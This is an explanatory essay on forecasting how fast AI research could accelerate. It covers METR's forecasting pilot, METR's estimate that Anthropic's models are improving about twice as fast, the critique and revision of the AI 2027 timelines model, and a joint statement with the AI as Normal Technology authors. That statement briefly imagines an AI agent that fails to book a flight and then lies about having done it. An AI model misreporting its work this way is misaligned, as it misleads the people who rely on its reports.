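Both groups thought post-training improvements the likeliest part of AI progress to speed up, and a big acceleration in physical computing power unlikely.

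The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters went from 8% to 18%. That change takes a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts' change takes a ratio of 1.03. Someone who gives the acceleration an 8% chance overall, and 18% if AI beats the researchers, can give AI at most a 44% chance of beating them, since 0.44 × 18% is about 8%. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from disagreement about whether AI would become that good at research in time.

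METR concluded that observing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. The median forecasts support this only if AI can compete. Suppose a typical superforecaster gives AI a 30% chance of beating the researchers and a typical expert gives it 50% (both figures are invented). If AI failed, the superforecaster's estimate of the chance of acceleration would have to fall to about 3.7%, and the expert's only to 19.5%. They would then be almost 16 points apart, further than when they started.

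There are several possible reasons why the experts' median forecast hardly changed. They may have thought AI was almost certain to beat human researchers on these projects, in which case their 20% already took it into account. Some may have raised their forecasts while others lowered theirs, leaving the median the same. Or they may have thought that an AI could complete projects very well and still be far from automating research. Their answer to another question favours this last explanation. They thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. A researcher also decides which projects are worth a month of work, and an AI could be excellent at assigned projects without being able to do that.

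Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical that AI research would accelerate, even if AI could replace researchers. Economists have offered reasons for such doubts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu, who argue that computing power and researchers' labour complement each other in large experiments, and Erdil and Barnett, who argue that automating AI research alone probably won't accelerate AI progress.

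The pilot also asked about RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that take people about a day. Neither group thought they would learn much from a score above human performance, because many of them already expected one by 2027. One participant called a score of 1.4, roughly the average of the best human results, very likely, and another put it at 50% or more. The results also seem to have little to do with whether AI research would accelerate. The second participant suspected that developers would end up training for the test, and a third thought the tasks left out novelty and open-ended planning, which would matter most for a large acceleration.

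Later accounts have simplified these findings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives both starting medians correctly but says "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18%, when only the superforecasters' estimate had risen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the 8% to 20% range among the best evidence in favour of acceleration. This gives the range too much weight, since the forecasters thought the acceleration improbable and based their judgments on evidence that others could examine directly.

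### Agreement about speed, disagreement about consequences

The forecasters also estimated the chances of four extreme societal events, chosen as rough signs of explosive growth or instability. The events included world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' medians were above 18% for every event and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%, at least a 36-fold difference. These estimates did not assume any particular level of AI progress.

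Both groups gave much higher probabilities when they supposed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Their estimates rose by similar proportions, which adds few percentage points to an estimate near zero. For example, if both tripled, 18% would become 54% and 0.5% would become 1.5%, and the gap would widen from 17.5 percentage points to 52.5.

The participants' written explanations show two sources of this disagreement. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected that to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant that. They also doubted that general intelligence would have this effect, because of physical and technical obstacles and human intervention. The first source is partly a difference in how the groups interpreted the supposition. Clarifying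 the wording would not remove the second, which resembles the disagreement that remained in the 2023 study.

### What people expect to believe

The pilot's forecasters expected to roughly agree about acceleration once AI beat human researchers on month-long projects, but they may still disagree when that happens. Other news will come out alongside the result, and either side may dispute whether the projects were really open-ended. People are also bad at predicting their own reactions, as the concerned participants were in 2023.

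Organisers can test such predictions by returning to the forecasters after the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes an attempt in biology. The company Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, and wanted forecasters to record in advance how the results would change their estimates of biological risk. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's estimates, the range of their own estimates narrowed notably. This is encouraging, but seeing each other's estimates may have caused some of the narrowing.

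A conditional forecast also doesn't show what causes what. If superforecasters think an acceleration is more likely in a world where AI beats researchers, part of the reason may be that such a world probably also has more investment and better chips.

METR calls its results only suggestive and warns that some of the medians are fragile. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person near the middle could shift it noticeably. On several questions, participants differed by orders of magnitude. The experts had all done some forecasting of AI trends, but only one had a doctorate in computer science, and they were not a representative sample of the field. METR also found signs that participants understood some concepts differently, despite careful definitions.

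### Inside Anthropic

Fifteen months later, METR measured acceleration directly at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

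METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR rounded this to a doubling in its overall judgement, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team.

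METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might. Lorica notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

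A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in the speed of the researchers' own work. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, roughly calculates that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. This assumes that algorithms had supplied between half and two thirds of the growth. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

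Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, which gives a factor of 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates a factor of roughly 10, with wide uncertainty. On the same assumptions, the pilot's threefold acceleration would need algorithms to improve 4 to 5 times as fast, which would take 16 to 25 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

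Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12. This match provides less support than it appears to. METR (2026), in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

### Sceptical readings

Doubled progress over one year could reflect a single jump. METR's newer trend is about 29 index points a year, roughly twice the older trend of about 15. A year at the old pace plus a one-off gain of 14 points would also total 29, but the following year would add only 15. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted the data and found that they fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which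 is still some acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a jump with no change in the underlying pace could explain the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out.

The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, leaves more room for doubt. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

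Sarma and colleagues raise a different objection to this kind of evidence, that research may need growing automation just to keep up its current pace. The objection works well against figures on AI use. For example, Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer, which measures their AI use but not how much faster research went. The objection is weaker against METR's index, which measures the models that the research produced.

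The index's implications for harder-to-measure abilities are less clear. One critic quoted by Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system cannot game. Patel replies that some measurable skills are already general, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and that methods invented for one task have often worked on many. METR says the link between its benchmark results and broader ability is uncertain.

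Anthropic's redactions also force readers to take a good deal on trust, as Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, and acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

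The redactions do not necessarily hide a weaker case. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, its private report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

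### How close this comes to the pilot's conditions

The pilot's forecasters had agreed that open-ended, month-long projects were important, but METR's assessment of Anthropic did not test those. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers on tasks of about 40 hours, roughly a working week. Those tasks are shorter than month-long projects, but the length of tasks that AI can complete had been doubling every four months on METR's original graph. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to 160, about a working month, in eight months.

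But that trend came mostly from tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If METR is right about Anthropic, a large acceleration began before AI could reliably do such work, so forecasters who wait for the month-long condition before raising their estimates may be waiting for the wrong signal.

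The outcomes are more alike than the conditions, but METR's twofold figure and the pilot's threefold figure have different baselines. The pilot compared future progress with progress from 2018 to 2024. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* quotes a version of Anthropic's own threshold that uses the same baseline and is set at twice that pace. METR compared progress over the past year with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024. Progress may therefore have been faster in METR's baseline period than in the pilot's. If it was 1.5 times as fast, a doubling would bring Anthropic to the pilot's threefold speed.

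If the two baselines were equally fast, and gains on the index translate steadily into effective compute, Anthropic made two years' worth of progress at the old pace between October 2025 and October 2026. To reach a threefold acceleration over two years, it would need to make another four years' worth in the next twelve months, or average three times the old pace over a later two-year period ending before 2029.

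## Critics review the AI 2027 forecasting model

METR's pilot gave readers the forecasters' numbers and some of their reasons. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, published a numerical model with open code, which critics could examine more thoroughly. The model accompanied *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent within about a year. The group also offered to pay people who found errors.

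The model had a timelines part, which forecast when AI would automate coding, and a takeoff part, which forecast how fast AI would improve afterwards. The most detailed critique examined only the timelines part, so the corrections mostly concern dates.

### How the model produced its dates

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, defined as an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the AI per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

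Their simpler method extends METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person needs for them. These were the main inputs:

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in March 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
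| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that the doubling time stays constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |

Most of the estimates had wide ranges. Lifland's estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs ranged from one month to 1,200 years.

In working hours, 1.5 months is about 250 hours, so the horizon has to double ten times to get there from 15 minutes. With a constant doubling time, that takes 45 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes:

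4.5 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 29 months

Lifland's required horizon is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but less than eight months if the doublings accelerate.

The model then adds about four months to make the coder cheap and fast, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they have released. It also accounts for AI speeding up research. A progress multiplier of 2 means algorithms improve twice as fast as they would without AI. Lifland's median multiplier rises from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. He and Jurkovic ran the simulation many times with values drawn from their ranges, and both got a median of 2027.

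A more complex method starts from the date when AI reaches a score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, roughly the level of the best human. It then adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. Professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch estimated the same gaps. These are the largest, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|
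| Completing longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Handling large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without supplied tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 18.3 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

FutureSearch's median date for superhuman coding was 2032, compared with Lifland's 2028. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* treats the RE-Bench date as a rough point of agreement and uses the gaps to explain FutureSearch's later forecast. FutureSearch expected AI to master long tasks sooner than Lifland did, but its estimate of the time needed for AI to work without supplied feedback was three times his. The shared framework showed where the two sides differed, much as a search for cruxes would.

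AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then adjusts for AI speeding up the work. Its median estimate for the step from a superhuman coder to an AI that matches the best human researcher is four years of human work, with a 15% chance that the step takes no time. The forecast gives the superhuman coder a progress multiplier of 5, which shortens four years to 48/5 = 9.6 months, or less if AI keeps getting better at research during the step. The calculation assumes that computing power for training does not increase, so it describes a software intelligence explosion.

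### The critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the timelines part that was almost as long as the original write-up. The AI Futures Project published its full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in December.

Titotal mainly criticized the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The model treated the 10% as certain, and the write-up gave little reason for it. Titotal fitted this kind of curve and a gentler one to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted the past about equally well, but by 2030 the accelerating curve gave an infinite horizon and the gentler one gave a horizon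 of a few months.

The AI Futures Project conceded that its reasoning about accelerating growth in time horizons had been underdeveloped, but concluded that it should have given acceleration more weight. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures tasks by how long people take. A horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite, so growth must accelerate at some point if such an AI is ever built. The group also argued that moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires better planning and error correction, which carry over from one long task to another, while moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends more on separate pieces of knowledge.

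The argument from infinite horizons is sound if an AI with an infinite horizon is possible, but it does not show that the acceleration starts before AI automates coding. Lifland estimated the difficulty of different doublings of the time horizon without checking what his answers implied. His estimates suggested that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. He concluded that the model's curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

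Titotal also pointed out that the starting data hardly affect the accelerating curve. If AI in 2025 could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks instead of 15-minute ones, it would need about 36 extra doublings. These would take 13 years at a constant rate, but on the accelerating curve they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months. The AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, since the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. This is a reasonable way to use the curve, but it confirms that the forecast depends mainly on judgments about the current doubling time and how quickly it shrinks.

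Running the model backwards exposed a mistake. For 2022, titotal got a progress multiplier of about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing research down. Jurkovic himself thought that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Halfway to the superhuman coder, Lifland had intended the multiplier to be:

1 + √((1.1 − 1) × (8.5 − 1)) ≈ 1.87

The code did not subtract the 1 and add it back, so it calculated √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06 and greatly overestimated how much AI sped up research. With the mistake fixed, the accelerating curve fitted METR's past data much better, while the constant doubling time fitted the earliest points worse. The AI Futures Project admitted that the better fit was partly luck, because it had not tested the model against past data before publication.

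Titotal's remaining complaint was that the model looked more empirical than it was. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates each forecaster had chosen separately. A widely shared graph that seemed to show the model's forecast did not come from the model. The group agreed that it should have explained both points better and added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment.

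It still defended using judgment, arguing that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will transform the economy, and that refusing to give a number only hides the assumption. Titotal recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and declined to propose another model. Lifland replied that extreme uncertainty could mean anything from spreading the probability evenly over 1,000 years to giving some weight to the short timelines common inside AI companies, and that these call for different plans. He is right that people can't avoid such assumptions, but that doesn't show how much weight this model deserves.

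### How far the dates moved

Shortly after the critique appeared, Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo that it was not strong enough to move their overall median significantly. He later edited the reply to say that it might.

The group eventually fixed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified, and made a few smaller improvements of its own. With Lifland's inputs, these changes moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Fixing the progress multiplier accounted for nine months of the 27-month shift. Each critic received $500.

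Lifland and Kokotajlo do not simply adopt the model's output, so their own forecasts moved differently. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates for an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) or August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
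| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the scenario came out, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but both medians were already later than that. News reports mistakenly presented the move to later dates as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027.

Criticism caused only part of the change. Lifland says he moved to 2033 because of the corrections and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and to 2035 because of early results from the group's next model. Kokotajlo gave his August figure after talking to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and said in November that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario. He had also moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, before publication, after reviewing Lifland and Jurkovic's work, mainly because their argument about the gaps convinced him.

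### The revised model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) covers timelines and takeoff in one simulation. It replaces the superhuman coder with a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model keeps the accelerating time horizon, but in the median case each doubling requires 8% less progress than the last, instead of 10%.

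After AI automates coding, further acceleration comes from its research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a rival model that does not treat research taste separately, so it can forecast timelines but not takeoff.

The forecast dates soon moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

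In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, and that people disagree strongly about how fast the trend in time horizons accelerates. So it added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date in spring 2028.

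All three approaches gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they accept that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The growth rate for uplift also came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three independent teams had reached it.

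### What Lifland thinks about takeoff

Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the revised model predicts. In January 2026, his median date for the automated coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, and his median date for an AI that matches top experts was 1.5 years earlier, so he put the two milestones about three years closer together. His reason was that the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and the wider economy.

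The mid-2026 update made the model's takeoff somewhat slower. It added the time companies need to retrain their models before they can benefit from better algorithms, which earlier versions had left out, and this made very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland kept his adjustment toward a faster takeoff, now also citing the automation of chip production.

The takeoff forecast had limited influence on the scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said that the forecast helped the team decide how to space the milestones. But they made few changes, because making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have required too much rewriting. The forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning, so finding an error in them would not necessarily have changed the story.

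### Whom the method reached

People who build an explicit model together may still not converge in their forecasts. Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were three years apart in April 2025 and about four years apart in January 2026. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader noted that their forecasts still hadn't moved closer together and asked which milestones would resolve the difference. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Another team member said they should discuss it more among themselves.

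The model does at least show where some of the difference lies. One input is the rate at which AI's research taste improves, which Lifland had set at 2.1 and Kokotajlo at 3. After both saw preliminary results from a new test of research taste, Lifland raised his estimate to 2.3, while Kokotajlo kept his at 3 because it was already higher than his colleagues'.

Short-term forecasts have not done much to settle the disagreement either. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises a 2025 survey of 413 forecasters. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later.

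Disagreements with people who reject the model's framework are harder to resolve. In one online exchange, a critic said that refining the input ranges added little because basic assumptions, such as the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, already determined the conclusion. One of the forecast's authors conceded that the group had not prioritised addressing sceptics with detailed reasons for their views. The author denied that the model assumes an explosion, noting that at least a tenth of its simulations did not reach superintelligence until after 2100 and that users could enter values that made an explosion unlikely.

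That answer should satisfy a sceptic who thinks the returns to research are lower than the group does. It offers little to someone who doubts that METR's tasks are a good guide to automating research, because they can't express that doubt by changing the doubling time. Another commenter objected to giving any exact median for something so unprecedented, and would have reported a range of medians. The author who made the concession had felt much the same about Epoch AI's rival model. The AI 2027 team later tried writing a joint statement instead with one group of sceptics, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

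## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The sceptics were Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and expect AI to be just as transformative. But they expect the transformation to take decades, because a new capability changes little until companies build products with it, users learn to work with them, and business models, laws and norms adapt. They also think people will have a lasting role, partly in controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

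Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen expect AI to break this pattern. They think progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, and that superintelligence will more likely than not follow within the next decade.

### A failed search for disagreements

In July 2025, Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher at Anthropic, attended a two-day workshop that CSET hosted. The participants tried to find near-term questions they strongly disagreed on, and were surprised when they failed. They disagreed wildly about the long run, but their forecasts for the next few years largely overlapped. Yudkowsky and Christiano had run into the same difficulty in 2021.

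Carlini then brought the five authors together and wrote a first draft based on his conversations with them. They rewrote it until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the result that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, on Asterisk magazine's Substack. It lists 11 points of agreement, many with a note on where the two sides disagree, and gives no numerical probabilities.

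### What they agreed on

Several of the points depend on strong AGI, which the statement defines as AI that can learn, adapt, operate autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. All five authors expect AI to be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect AI to speed up AI research before then, but not dramatically, because when one part of the research is automated, some other part will hold up the rest. They also agree that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that in that case their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

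All five think that by 2027 or 2028 AI could match or beat human experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also agree that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is in practice. (Scores can understate ability too, according to *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, a 2026 essay in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter. For example, a CAPTCHA may stop an agent that could have done the rest of the task.)

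AI may also keep failing at simple tasks. None of the five would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI asked to book a flight to Paris sometimes got lost on the website, booked nothing and then lied about it. They expect early 2029 to look basically like 2025 and think strong AGI will probably not have arrived by then. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, only barely agreed to this last point. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively.

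The remaining points mostly concern policy. The authors agree that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, although only the AI 2027 authors expect an explosion at all. Both groups say governments should look out for one, which a government can do without deciding who is right about takeoff.

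### What they still disputed

The authors did not specify what would settle their remaining disagreements, but their positions suggest some tests:

| Question | AI 2027 authors | Kapoor and Narayanan | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far do benchmarks overstate usefulness? | Less far; some are important evidence about automating AI research | Very far; a top score does not mean AI can do the job | Does AI take over the work soon after it masters the benchmark? |
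| Can automated AI research outrun the wider economy? | Yes, capabilities could explode first | No, a lack of real-world data and other limits will slow it | Does progress keep accelerating once AI does nearly all the research? |
| When will AI become reliable at everyday tasks? | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later | By 2035, is AI as dependable as a travel agent? |
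| Will people still do many jobs better than AI? | Not after strong AGI arrives | Yes, for at least 50 years | In how many occupations do people still outperform the best AI? |

The second question is about takeoff. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI 2027 side argues that slow diffusion hardly matters inside AI companies, which face little regulation and quickly adopt their own latest models. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that some knowledge can be gained only in the real world. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, partly because safety concerns limited how fast developers could gather experience on real roads. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarises another part of Narayanan's argument, that people may not want to be guinea pigs for a system that still has bugs.

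The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how inefficiently today's AI learns from data. This shows that the limit could change, but not how soon.

Even a clear answer on takeoff might not settle the wider dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that recursive self-improvement is not a crux for them. They think the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, where a better design can't remove them. But they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

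Economic data will not distinguish the two views for some time. *AI 2027* depicts AI advancing inside AI companies while the wider economy stays ordinary through 2027, then transforms rapidly in 2028. Both sides therefore expect ordinary growth and employment until AI has automated AI research, so observing them gives a likelihood ratio close to 1.

According to a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

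### The debate between Kokotajlo and Narayanan

Kokotajlo and Narayanan had argued in public before they wrote the statement. They appeared together in November 2024 on Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), a podcast that looks for common ground between opponents. In June 2025 they debated for about 70 minutes on Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025).

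Kokotajlo asked for an alternative to the AI 2027 scenario, and Narayanan answered that the world in 2027 would look more or less as it did in 2025. Kokotajlo expected the same, so this apparent disagreement disappeared almost at once.

They then discussed superintelligence, which Kokotajlo defined as AI that is better than the best humans at every important cognitive task, even if only slightly. Narayanan asked why a slight advantage would cause a dramatic acceleration. He thought most tasks were like writing, where lack of knowledge and disagreement about quality limit performance, rather than like chess, where computing power is the limit.

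Kokotajlo replied that in many fields the best people are several times as productive as ordinary professionals, so the ultimate limit is unlikely to lie just above the best human. He estimated that SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing, and thought superintelligent AI could go several times faster still. Narayanan objected that a faster surgeon does little for a hospital if its other work takes as long as before.

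They found a clearer crux when they discussed how cautious organisations would be. Narayanan cited Air Canada, which had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave wrong information. He expected liability to make companies develop ways to control AI before they relied on it for anything important. Kokotajlo agreed that most companies are cautious now, but he predicted that once superintelligence existed, AI companies would use the race with China to persuade governments to set that caution aside. Narayanan thought the public would resist.

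About halfway through, Kokotajlo suggested that Narayanan held two separate views: that superintelligence was not coming soon, and that it would not transform the economy quickly if it arrived. Narayanan agreed, which split the dispute into one question about when superintelligence would arrive and another about how quickly it would transform the economy if it did.

Kokotajlo then asked what would happen if very powerful AI arrived by the end of 2027. Narayanan conceded that if research on controlling AI had not sped up as well, "we're in a bad place". Kokotajlo said that another 15 years would make him much more optimistic. Their disagreement about the danger therefore depends partly on when each expects such AI to arrive.

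The debate made the cruxes clearer than the statement did, because each man could ask for the reasons behind an answer and test them with a hypothetical. The statement recorded dates and exact areas of agreement better. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations to written rebuttals, and say they took part in eight to ten over about a year. They find it easier to understand the other side in a live exchange, and easier to ask stupid questions when they can edit a private conversation before publishing it. They declined to answer the AI Futures Project's critique point by point because they thought it mostly missed their argument, for instance by treating self-improvement as the main disagreement.

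### What the statement achieved

The statement gives policymakers a set of claims that both camps accept. It also corrects some misreadings, such as that Kapoor and Narayanan consider AI trivial, or that AI 2027 made a confident prediction about 2027. One reader thanked the authors for taking away expert disagreement as an excuse to abandon all caution.

The statement also included Kapoor and Narayanan, who would probably have refused to join a forecasting exercise because they argue that probabilities of AI risk lack a meaningful foundation. The AI Futures Project had complained that it could not get them to commit to a timeline, and guessed that they had 50 to 100 years in mind. The statement at least records that they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for the next 50 years.

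But broad wording can hide large differences. Suppose Kokotajlo gave strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029 and Narayanan gave it 1% (both figures are invented). Both could sign a statement that it probably won't arrive by then, though their odds differ by a factor of 66. The claims about what "may" or could "possibly" happen are weaker still, since almost no outcome would contradict them.

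The project did not ask anyone for a revised forecast, so it can't show whether the discussions changed anyone's forecast. The three AI 2027 authors had moved their medians later since April, but they attributed the change to events and to improvements in their model.

Another reader asked which observations over the next two or three years would change each side's mind most. For example, the reader asked whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research while people supplied the creative ideas. The statement contains no answer, but its authors said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures.

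### How the predictions look in 2026

There is already evidence about the prediction that AI research would accelerate, but not dramatically. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter on average as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. The amount of code is a poor measure of useful work, but the difference is consistent with the view that faster coding moves the bottleneck to other parts of research. Still, Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The joint statement doesn't define "dramatically", so its authors could disagree about whether the prediction has failed.

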